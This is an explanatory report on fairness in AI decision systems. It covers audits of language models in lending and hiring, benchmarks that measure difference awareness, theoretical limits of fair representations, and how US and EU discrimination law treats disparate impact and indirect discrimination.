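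Three of the four models denied the minority-neighborhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% when the same applications came from white neighborhoods. Mistral-7B's decisions barely differed. But when it denied both versions, it gave significantly more reasons for the minority-neighborhood version in 12 of 15 comparisons, which would leave those applicants with more to fix before reapplying. Telling the models to ignore demographics did not reliably narrow the gaps and sometimes widened them. However, the prompts stated the percentage of minority residents, which a lender could leave out.

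Other audits use the four-fifths rule. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) adopts it for language models in recruitment. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which examines a vendor's hiring algorithm, also requires the difference in selection rates to be statistically significant, and applies both tests to each position separately.

None of these definitions uses the true outcome. Nobody knows how well a fictitious applicant would have done the job or whether a rejected borrower would have repaid, so the two paired audits could not test equalized odds or sufficiency. They relied instead on the assumption that group membership should make no difference to the answer.

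### When identical treatment is the mistake

That assumption suits a hiring decision but is wrong for some questions people ask a language model. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of the United States military draft, which applies to men but not women. A clothing store that bans headwear can forbid a job applicant to wear a baseball cap, but the law requires it to reasonably accommodate a hijab. In medicine, a model that ignores race can be worse at correcting for racial disparities. Yet 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks that Wang and colleagues reviewed treated any difference between groups as a fault.

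They call the ability to recognize relevant differences "difference awareness" and built eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each to measure it. Four are descriptive, with questions about facts, such as what discrimination law permits or which religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum. The other four are normative, with questions that require value judgments, such as which of two assumptions is more harmful. Half the questions in each benchmark call for singling out one group, and the other half call for treating both alike.

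Let A be the number of times a model singles out the right group when it should, and W the number of times it singles out a group when it should treat both alike. The two metrics are

DiffAware = A/1,000

CtxtAware = A/(A + W)

A model that makes 600 correct distinctions between groups and 200 unwarranted ones scores 0.6 on DiffAware and 0.75 on CtxtAware. Random guessing scores about a third on both. A model that always treats groups alike scores zero on DiffAware.

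Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on established fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores. Telling a model to be unbiased lowered its DiffAware scores on nearly every benchmark, including factual ones. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was.

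In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the four normative benchmarks on ten models, some of them much newer. GPT-5.6 Luna's DiffAware scores were as follows.

| Benchmark | Direct answer | Asked again | Two-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17% | 1% | 42% |
| Harmful phrases | 27% | 12% | 44% |
| Affirmative action | 77% | 25% | 90% |
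| Cultural appropriation | 40% | 12% | 56% |

The "asked again" column averages the results of three follow-up prompts. Two include an instruction to avoid bias, and the third only repeats the question. Just repeating the question cut the affirmative-action score from 77% to 6%, so the instruction to avoid bias can't fully explain the drop.

The two-step prompt has the model choose which of two principles of justice applies before it answers the question. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often have difference awareness but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. The prompt may also make models distinguish between groups too readily. In the first step, GPT-5.6 Luna answered that group differences mattered in 97% of the affirmative-action questions, when they mattered in only half. On that benchmark, the two-step prompt gave all ten models their highest DiffAware score, but it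 ranked only about third of five methods, on average, for overall accuracy.

Scores can also depend heavily on wording. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that one small model, Llama 3.2 (3B), scored from 0.015 to 0.444 on the harmful-phrases benchmark across 22 prompts.

The normative benchmarks also depend on contested values. In one, the correct answer favors a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts, which someone who opposes affirmative action would mark wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore advise users to pick the benchmarks that match their purposes and not to average the scores. The descriptive benchmarks avoid this problem. A model that ignored group membership everywhere would pass both paired audits but would answer the question about the draft incorrectly.

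### Fair parts, unfair whole

A model that passes a fairness test on its own may also produce unfair results as part of a larger system. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved that a system can be unfair even when each of its components is fair. They mainly used individual fairness as their definition.

Suppose a website has room for one advertisement. Ana and Ben are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids to reach each of them with probability 0.8. A household-goods store bids for Ana with probability 0.6 and for Ben with probability 0.1, because Ana is much more likely to buy something. Each advertiser treats similar people similarly for its own purpose. But the store always outbids the employer, so the job advertisement appears only when the store does not bid:

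Ana: (1 − 0.6) × 0.8 = 32%

Ben: (1 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 72%

Ben is more than twice as likely to see the job, and the employer could not discover this by testing its own bidding. Dwork and Ilvento cite a similar effect that Lambrecht and Tucker found in practice, where advertisers' demand for some groups' attention caused gender-neutral ads to be delivered unevenly.

One remedy is for the website to choose an advertiser at random and let only that one bid. If each advertiser is equally likely to be chosen, Ana and Ben each have a 40% chance of seeing the job. However, the chance that Ben sees no advertisement, leaving the space empty, rises from 18% to 55%.

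The same problem can arise when one language model summarizes résumés and another ranks the summaries. The employer would have to test the final ranking, because testing each model separately could miss the problem.

### Features for every task

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful set of features can guarantee that every decision based on it will be fair. Developers therefore can't rely on cleaning a model's features once instead of testing each use.

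A change of population alone can break demographic parity. Suppose a school selects pupils for tutoring when their data show poor attendance. At another school, everyone in group A might have poor attendance and everyone in group B good attendance, so the same rule would select all of group A and none of group B. Any rule that selects some people and rejects others would produce a similarly extreme gap in some possible population.

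For equalized odds, the problem arises even if the population stays the same. Suppose the features perfectly predict who would fail math and who would fail reading, and only some of those pupils would fail both. Someone could then use the math prediction to assign places in a reading program. If 50% of group A and 20% of group B would fail math, and failing one subject is unrelated to failing the other within each group, the false positive rates for reading would also be 50% and 20%. When features perfectly predict two outcomes, using each prediction for the other outcome can satisfy equalized odds in both cases only if the groups have equal base rates for each outcome.

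This standard is demanding because every rule that anyone could build on the features has to be fair. *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the result on demographic parity rules out a guarantee for all tasks but leaves open fairness on a specific one. *Fair Representation* (2021) shows that features can guarantee approximate fairness on unknown tasks, though those features distinguish somewhat less well between people.

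Matsui Smola and Smola found that even for a single task, features that satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds carry no predictive signal when base rates differ, for the same reason that a score satisfying both predicts no better than a lottery. Features that satisfy only one of the two can still be predictive. For example, a pupil's rank within her own group satisfies demographic parity because it has the same distribution in both groups, and it can still help predict whether she will fail.

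They also tested three methods for learning fair features on their COMPAS and income data. Most of the resulting features kept much less predictive signal than the theoretical limit allowed for their level of unfairness. Setting a separate cut-off for each group on an ordinary score reached the limit over part of the range. This suggests that developers do better to keep the information in the prediction and adjust the decision.

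### Choosing the definition later

Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022) take this approach in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*. They start with a multicalibrated predictor, which is calibrated for many overlapping groups at once. If the boys and girls in group B who share a score of 0.5 had different risks of failing, a predictor multicalibrated for those subgroups would give them different scores.

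The decision-maker then chooses a definition and sets the cut-offs to satisfy it, without retraining the predictor or collecting new outcomes. With the original tutoring scores, a school that wanted demographic parity could offer places to 320 of the 500 pupils in group A who score 0.8, and to the 320 pupils in group B who score 0.5. If it later preferred equalized odds, it could return to a cut-off of 0.3 for everyone. A model trained from the start to satisfy parity might have lost the information needed to switch.

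The method also works when people belong to several groups. It uses one adjustable number per group, and a person's cut-off depends on the numbers for all the groups she belongs to. Ten overlapping groups therefore require ten numbers, rather than a separate cut-off for each of up to 1,024 combinations. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that the resulting decisions are about as accurate as those of the best fair model in a chosen class. Their proof requires the predictor to be calibrated both within each group and among the people each model in that class would select. Their preliminary experiments on Pennsylvania census data agree with the theory.

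The method requires clear group membership, representative training data and legal permission to consider the group. Getting that permission is a serious obstacle in American consumer lending, where lenders may not use race directly in their decisions. Each predictor also covers only one outcome. A school can change its definition of fairness by changing the cut-offs, without retraining the predictor, but changing the cut-offs can't turn a prediction of medical costs into a prediction of illness. A company that used one language model for hiring, lending and medical triage would still need separate outcome data and a separate calibrated prediction for each use.

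## Which definition does United States law require?

No federal discrimination statute requires an employer, a landlord or a lender to satisfy a particular group-fairness definition. The statutes forbid disparate treatment, and some also forbid disparate impact. A disparate impact case proceeds through a sequence of arguments, and different statistics matter at different points. The ban on disparate treatment limits what a decision-maker may do about a disparity it has found.

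### The three steps of a disparate impact case

Disparate impact law began with Griggs v. Duke Power, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971 under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Duke Power required workers to have a high-school education or pass an intelligence test, and both requirements excluded Black people more often than white people. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly related to how well people did the job. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII.

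The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the part of the Justice Department that advises federal agencies on the law, sets out the three steps of a claim that reaches trial:

1. The person suing shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
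3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

Suppose the pupils in the tutoring table were job applicants, and "would fail" became "would do the job well". The employer interviews everyone with a score above 0.3, which is 50% of group A and 32% of group B. A rejected applicant from group B can rely on this gap at the first step, provided she can trace it to the scoring model rather than to something else the employer does. The employer might reply that capable applicants in both groups have an 80% chance of an interview, but that would not end the case, because courts usually compare how often each group's applicants pass the test in question. The employer may therefore still have to justify a system that satisfies equalized odds.

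At the second step, the employer could show that 68% of the people it interviews would do the job well, compared with 12% of those it rejects. This evidence depends on the accuracy of the label, and past hiring decisions may not record who can do the work. Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the central question about any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. She is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII.

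At the third step, the applicant must point to a better system. Suppose another assessment costs the same and also leads to 820 interviews, 560 of them with capable people, but 450 of the interviews go to group A and 370 to group B. The impact ratio rises from 0.64 to 0.82 and the employer loses nothing, so the employer has no good reason to refuse the new assessment. If it found only 550 capable people, the employer could argue that it was not equally effective.

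None of these steps has a fixed threshold. An employer whose test produces a large gap can still win if the test is valid and no better alternative exists, and an employer with a smaller gap can lose if it cannot justify its test.

A disparate-impact case also concerns a particular practice, not the employer's overall results. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion to supervisor. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates who had taken the test and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this final result was no defense against claims by Black candidates whom the test had eliminated. An employer that checks only its final hires may therefore miss a disparity for which it is liable.

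### What the four-fifths rule establishes

In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which explain how to check hiring tests for adverse impact and how to validate them. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, federal enforcement agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact and do not treat a higher ratio as such evidence. The EEOC explained in *Adoption of Questions and Answers to Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) that the rule is a practical way to direct agencies' attention to serious gaps, not a legal definition of discrimination.

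The guidelines allow exceptions to the four-fifths rule in both directions. If a small firm hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio of selection rates is 0.6, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8, so the gap is weak evidence. If a large firm selects 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, but chance would almost never produce a gap that large, which is about seven standard deviations. Courts often treat two or three as significant, so the firm could still have to justify its test even though it passes the four-fifths rule.

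The ratio also depends on whether one counts the people cleared or the people excluded. If a background check clears 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of clearance rates is 0.92. But the check excludes 2% of the first group and 10% of the second, so members of the second group are five times as likely to lose a job because of it.

The guidelines come closer to defining fairness when they describe a procedure as potentially unfair if one group tends to score lower than another and the difference does not appear in measures of job performance. This resembles the criteria of Cleary and Thorndike, who also compared test scores with later performance. But the guidelines call fairness a "developing concept" and request fairness studies only where an employer has enough workers to make them feasible. The agencies wrote two years after Petersen and Novick reviewed the rival definitions,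 and they did not choose among them.

### Limits on correcting a disparity

The simplest way for the employer to raise its impact ratio is to give group B a lower cut-off. Title VII forbids this if the groups are defined by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Since 1991, it has barred employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on any of these grounds. Congress was responding to race-norming, but the wording also covers the group-specific cut-offs that Narla tested. An employer that argued that a résumé-ranking model is not a "test" would still face the general ban on disparate treatment, because it would be holding applicants of different races to different standards.

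The ban applies whichever definition of fairness the employer is pursuing. Separate cut-offs chosen to equalize error rates are as open to legal challenge as those chosen to equalize selection rates. Calibration can also conflict with the ban. Hedden's example of the unlabelled coins showed that a calibrated score sometimes has to take group membership into account, and the ban covers adjusting test scores by race even when the purpose is to make them equally accurate.

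Changing the cut-off for everyone is lawful but may not help. With the tutoring scores, a cut-off of 0.6 would select nobody from group B. A cut-off of 0.1 would select everyone in group A but only 32% of group B, so the impact ratio would fall to 0.32. To reduce the disparity without treating the groups differently, the employer would need another assessment, better data or a different account of what the job requires.

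The timing of an employer's action also matters. In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, gave promotion exams in its fire department. On the lieutenants' exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black candidates and 20% of Hispanic candidates. The impact ratios were 0.54 for Black candidates and 0.34 for Hispanic candidates. No Black candidate ranked high enough for an immediate promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact suit, and 18 firefighters who had passed then sued it for disparate treatment.

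In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four. It held that an employer may take such a step only if it has a strong basis in evidence for believing it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The pass rates failed the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, which was enough for the first step of a claim. But this did not justify discarding the results, because the city had little evidence that the examinations were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally valid alternative.

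The Court added in Ricci that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. This suggests that a developer takes less legal risk by comparing several models before deployment than by replacing one after applicants have received their results. Ricci does not settle how far this permission extends. Many technical methods use race or sex to train a model that does not use them when it scores applicants. The model applies one standard to everyone, but the developer chose that standard partly for its effect on different groups.

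The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Applied literally, this would make it risky to choose one of two equally accurate models because it produces a smaller racial gap. Yet in the same opinion, the office accepts the third step of a disparate impact claim, under which an employer can be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap. Employers can't comply with that step unless they are allowed to compare the gaps and act on the comparison. The office doesn't explain how to reconcile the two positions, so an employer that changes models should have evidence that the new one is at least as good at predicting job performance.

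### Employment, housing and credit

The legal basis for disparate impact differs between fields, and so does the ease with which an administration can remove it.

| | Employment | Housing | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main statute | Title VII, 1964 | Fair Housing Act, 1968 | Equal Credit Opportunity Act, 1974 |
| Basis for disparate impact | Supreme Court in 1971, then the statute's text from 1991 | Supreme Court ruling in 2015 | Federal regulation, until July 2026 |
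| What can justify a disparity | Job-relatedness and business necessity | A valid interest served by the policy | A legitimate business need, under the former regulation |

In housing, the main authority is Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project. The plaintiff alleged that Texas had concentrated tax credits for low-income housing in Black inner-city areas instead of white suburbs. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. It required plaintiffs to show that a particular policy caused the disparity, and it allowed defendants to explain the interests their policies served. Courts therefore review a landlord's tenant-screening score in much the same steps as an employer's test, and the score does not have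 to meet a fixed ratio.

Disparate impact claims had a weaker legal basis in credit law than under Title VII. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate, but unlike Title VII it doesn't set out the steps of a disparate impact claim, and the Supreme Court has never ruled that it allows one. Regulation B, which implements the act, had recognized an "effects test". A final rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed the regulation, effective July 21, 2026. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, this was the first time in nearly 50 years that the responsible regulator had taken the position that the act does not authorize disparate impact liability. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

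The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, which let lenders design loans for groups with particular social needs. These programs are one of the few remedies in American law that openly take group membership into account, and the National Consumer Law Center concludes that the rule practically eliminates them at for-profit lenders. A lender that finds a large gap in approvals now has fewer ways to address it directly and less reason to fear a disparate impact claim.

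The rule may not survive, as a suit in the federal court in Washington, D.C., seeks to strike it down. Since 2024, courts have had to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* describes it as unclear whether they will agree with the bureau. Mortgage lenders have another reason for caution because the Fair Housing Act also covers home loans. A bank could face a disparate impact claim for using a scoring model for mortgages but, if the rule stands, not for using the same model for car loans.

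Fairness is also harder to measure in credit than in employment. Employers have routinely collected applicants' race and sex, but federal rules mostly forbid lenders to ask for them outside mortgages. A lender that wants to calculate a fairness metric for its car loans usually has to estimate race from names and addresses, and errors in those estimates can distort the metric.

### The federal retreat since 2025

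The change in credit is part of a wider policy. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) quotes the order's aim of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". In December 2025, the Justice Department issued a rule rescinding parts of its regulations under Title VI, which prohibits discrimination by recipients of federal funds. The department argued that Title VI covers only intentional discrimination, and that Congress added disparate impact to Title VII but never to Title VI.

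Title VII itself is harder to change, so the administration has reinterpreted it. The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on June 9, 2026, at the EEOC's request. It argues that the EEOC's approach is unconstitutional because it makes employers liable for unequal results regardless of their likely intent, and so pressures them to make decisions by race. On its reading, disparate impact is only a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination, and each step of a claim changes accordingly:

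- The person suing must meet a demanding standard of proof that the challenged practice caused the disparity.
- The employer need only show that the practice is a reasonable way of serving a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and diploma requirements are presumptively job-related.
- The proposed alternative must be just as effective, and cost counts. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

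Under this reading, the applicant from group B would probably lose. The employer's model plainly predicts performance, and a dispute about the price or accuracy of the other assessment would be enough for her claim to fail at the third step.

The main difficulty for the opinion is Griggs, in which the Supreme Court ruled for the workers despite a finding that the company had no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. The company had segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts explain why people suspected discriminatory intent, but the Court said that good intent did not excuse practices that worked as "built-in headwinds". Congress then added to the statute a legal standard based on effects, job-relatedness and alternatives, with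 no mention of intent.

The opinion's best support is Louisiana v. Callais (2026), in which the Supreme Court read a provision of the Voting Rights Act to impose liability only where there is a strong inference of intentional discrimination, even though the provision mentions results. The Court might treat Title VII the same way. Until it does, the opinion states the administration's position but does not change the statute. Crowell & Moring note that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable for disparate impact. A lawyer quoted by SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, pointed out that private plaintiffs can still sue.

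The opinion also does not address age discrimination, for which a separate statute likewise allows disparate impact claims. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let job applicants aged 40 and over pursue a nationwide collective claim that Workday's screening software disadvantages older people.

Other agencies acted within weeks. On July 31, 2026, according to NT Lakis, the Office of Personnel Management removed the selection guidelines from its federal hiring rules but kept the requirement that hiring procedures be job-related and professionally developed. On July 23, the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop collecting employers' reports on the race and sex of their workers. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* quotes a lawyer who finds this ironic because employers use the same data to defend themselves.

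The EEOC also plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026) reports that the agency has planned separate actions for the guidance and the duty to keep records. The agency's agenda listed the guidance action at the final-rule stage, but Ogletree Deakins notes that the agenda only states the agency's intentions and does not change existing law. The proposed rescission has since gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The guidelines remain in effect until the agency completes the process.

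Employers would still be liable for disparate impact after rescission. The EEOC acknowledges in its regulatory plan that Title VII lets it make binding rules only on procedure, records and reporting, so it never had the power to make the four-fifths rule law. Employers would lose an official rule of thumb but could still face private suits. Courts would still have to decide how large a disparity matters, and might rely more on statistical significance, under which even a small gap can count against a large employer.

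### State rules

State law has become more important as federal agencies withdraw. In December 2025, New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted rules that explain how disparate impact works under the state's Law Against Discrimination. The rules apply to employment, housing, lending and other fields, cover automated tools, and follow the familiar sequence of disparity, justification and alternative.

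California's regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect on October 1, 2025. They make an employer's testing for bias relevant to a claim or a defense, including how recent and thorough the testing was, what the results were and how the employer responded. An employer that found a problem and ignored it would therefore gain little from having run the test. The regulations also require employers to keep the records for four years.

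Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI imposed a duty of reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined to include unlawful differences in impact. The legislature postponed the act in 2025, before that duty took effect. None of the three states required systems to satisfy a specific definition of group fairness.

### New York City's fixed metric

New York City came closer to requiring a particular definition with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. The law covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates about the tool.

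Under the city's rules, the auditor compares selection rates if the tool selects people. If the tool only scores them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Either way, the result is an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. The auditor may leave out a category with less than 2% of the data. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and continue to use the tool.

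The median is a poor substitute for the cut-off an employer uses. The median tutoring score is 0.2. Half of group A and 32% of group B score higher, so the audit would report an impact ratio of 0.64. But an employer with only 500 interviews to offer would give them all to the applicants who scored 0.8, all of whom are in group A, so its real impact ratio would be zero. The audit also does not test whether the scores predict performance, and it does not cover age or disability.

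Few employers have published the required documents. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and those that do decide for themselves whether the tool "substantially" assists their decisions, which outsiders cannot check. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because a missing report could mean either that the law did not apply or that the employer ignored it.

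Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

These figures show that specifying a metric achieves little if employers can decide that the rule does not apply to them. They provide little evidence about whether the impact ratio is the right metric. A better test would require every employer of a certain size to declare whether it uses a screening tool, so that the city could distinguish employers that don't use one from those that use one without an audit.

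### The case for one legal standard

A fixed standard has advantages. An employer would know before buying a system whether it was lawful, instead of waiting for a court to weigh validation studies and alternatives. Regulators and applicants could compare one employer with another. A fixed standard would also remove the main weakness of leaving the choice open, which is that a company can calculate several metrics and publish the one its system passes.

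The present system also burdens employers with paperwork. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 essential items of documentation for one kind of validation study under the 1978 guidelines, 19 for another and 25 for a third. It also cites a 192-page handbook that employers use to understand the guidelines. A small firm might reasonably prefer a single numerical standard, even a strict one.

But if the number were a minimum impact ratio, Hardt and colleagues' objection to demographic parity would apply, because an employer could reach it by choosing carelessly within one group. The employer would also have few lawful ways to comply. With the tutoring scores, no single cut-off reaches 0.8 unless the employer selects everyone or no one, and separate cut-offs are illegal. In Wards Cove v. Atonio (1989), the Supreme Court refused to let workers prove a case merely by comparing the racial composition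 of different jobs at a salmon cannery, because it thought that allowing this would leave many employers with no practical option except quotas.

Choosing another metric would create other problems. To equalize error rates, the employer would have to know how well rejected applicants would have performed. Requiring equal predictive values would still put the employer in the example at fault, even though capable people in both groups have the same chance of an interview. Any of these standards would also have to specify the label, and no single label suits both a warehouse and a law firm.

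The arguments for certainty and comparability are much stronger for reporting than for liability. A legislature could require every employer to report its selection rates at each stage of hiring, calculated at the cut-off it uses, along with the number of applicants and the evidence that the test predicts performance. Employers could no longer choose whichever metric suited them, and a rejected applicant would have much of what she needs for the first step of a claim. The employer could still defend a gap in selection rates by showing that the test measures what the job requires, and the applicant could still respond that a better test exists.

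## Which definition does European law require?

European Union law does not prescribe a group-fairness definition either, and it has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Most of its discrimination law is in four directives, which set minimum standards that each member state writes into its own law. National courts hear the cases and can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret a directive, but they apply the answer to the facts themselves.

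The four directives protect people at work from discrimination based on race, sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. For goods and services, including loans, they cover only race and sex. A bank whose model disadvantages older borrowers would not breach the directives, although national law may prohibit this.

Direct discrimination is lawful only under a few narrow exceptions. Unlike disparate treatment in the United States, it does not depend on intent, as Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*. It can also cover the use of a criterion that is "inseparably linked" to a protected characteristic. For example, the Court of Justice has treated discrimination because of pregnancy as direct sex discrimination, but it did not find country of birth inseparably linked to ethnic origin. Weerts and colleagues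 find it hard to predict how the Court would classify a model like Amazon's, which marked down graduates of women's colleges. The classification matters because an employer may be able to justify indirect discrimination by showing that its model works, but cannot defend direct discrimination that way.

### The test for indirect discrimination

Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule or practice puts a protected group at a "particular disadvantage" compared with other people, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Suppose the employer that interviews 50% of applicants from group A and 32% from group B now recruits in Europe.

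A court must first decide whom to compare. According to the Court of Justice, this depends on how widely the disputed rule applies. In one case, it rejected statistics about part-time workers in Berlin because the rule applied throughout Germany. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, show that the choice is difficult in online recruitment, where the comparison could include everyone who might have seen the advertisement, everyone who applied or only qualified applicants. The choice could decide the case against the employer, because the impact ratio is 0.64 among all applicants but there is no gap among those who would do the job well. An auditor can calculate both figures but cannot tell from them which comparison the law should use.

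The claimant must then show that the disadvantage is large enough. The Court of Justice has used phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more" but has set no general threshold. In Seymour-Smith (1999), two women challenged a British rule that let workers claim compensation for unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. About 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this requirement. The Court of Justice thought the gap did not look large enough, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time. When the case returned to Britain, the House of Lords decided the gap had lasted long enough to count, but upheld the rule as justified.

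Claimants do not always need statistics. When a German state gave preference to job applicants who had done military service, the Court of Justice considered the disadvantage to women obvious, because only men had to serve. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the burden of proof moves to the employer, and an employer's refusal to explain its system can count towards that case. The Court has declined to make employers hand over personal data about other people, but Grazioso and colleagues cite a 2025 ruling, Dun and Bradstreet Austria, that gives people a right to an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision about them was made.

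The employer must then justify the practice. Hiring capable people is a legitimate aim, but Wachter and colleagues doubt that purely economic reasons would be enough. To be an appropriate means, the model has to help the employer hire capable people. An employer might point to the model's accuracy, but accuracy proves little if the label it predicts is biased.

The means are necessary only if no less discriminatory method would achieve the same aim. The Dutch data protection regulator concluded that the country's tax authority failed this requirement when it used a model to choose which childcare-benefit claims to check. The model treated lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. But many foreigners were entitled to the benefit, so the authority could have used the actual eligibility conditions, such as a valid residence permit. The regulator based this conclusion on the eligibility rules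 and did not compare error rates.

Courts also weigh the harm against the aim, and the outcome can depend on which group is worse off. In a case about cuts to large pensions, which mostly affected men, an adviser to the Court of Justice argued that the cuts needed less justification because they did not worsen the existing inequality between the sexes. Most fairness metrics, however, give the same result whichever group is worse off.

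### The argument against automating fairness

Wachter and colleagues argue that the law deliberately leaves the choice of comparison group and threshold open, so that courts can consider how serious the harm is, whether it affects a minority and what injustice underlies it. A developer who builds these choices into a system makes them in advance, without the democratic authority of a court or a legislature. Wachter and colleagues therefore conclude that no metric can determine whether a system is lawful.

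Wachter and colleagues also see a weakness in the courts' reliance on intuition. Judges could easily see that a rule against part-time workers would mostly hurt women. But an algorithm may disadvantage people through combinations of features that nobody would recognize as suspicious, and the people affected may never learn how it treated others. The researchers want developers to produce standard statistics as an early warning and as evidence, while courts continue to interpret them.

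This is a persuasive account of current European law, but it does not show that a legal threshold is impossible, since a legislature would have the authority to adopt one. However, the Court's experience with a simpler test suggests that one number could not suit every case.

In many sex discrimination cases, the Court looked only at the people whom a rule disadvantaged and asked whether a large majority were women. In one case, it was enough that women made up 87% of the part-time workers in the Bavarian civil service. This test works reasonably well for groups that make up half the population but badly for minorities. Wachter and colleagues imagine a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees, where a rule disadvantages all 10 Black employees. If the rule also disadvantages 10 white employees, Black people are no longer a majority of those affected, even though it disadvantages every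 Black employee and only a tenth of the white ones.

### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues propose a different standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity. It compares a protected group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, among people who are alike in some relevant respect R:

disparity exists if D_R > A_R

D_R is the group's share of the rejected people with characteristic R, and A_R is its share of the accepted people with that characteristic. Suppose the European employer was recruiting for two jobs.

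| | Group A | Group B | Group B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job, interviewed | 450 | 180 | 28.6% |
| Warehouse job, rejected | 300 | 120 | 28.6% |
| Office job, interviewed | 50 | 140 | 73.7% |
| Office job, rejected | 200 | 560 | 73.7% |
| Both jobs, interviewed | 500 | 320 | 39.0% |
| Both jobs, rejected | 500 | 680 | 57.6% |

Overall, group B makes up 57.6% of rejected applicants but 39% of those interviewed. This is because most of group B applied for the office job, where the employer interviews 20% of applicants, rather than the warehouse job, where it interviews 60%. These rates are the same for every group, so within each job group B's share of rejected applicants equals its share of those interviewed, and there is no conditional disparity.

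Similarly, in the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study. In published data on six departments, women made up 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected. After adjusting for department, Wachter and colleagues put these shares at 42% and 40%, a slight advantage for women, who had tended to apply to more competitive departments.

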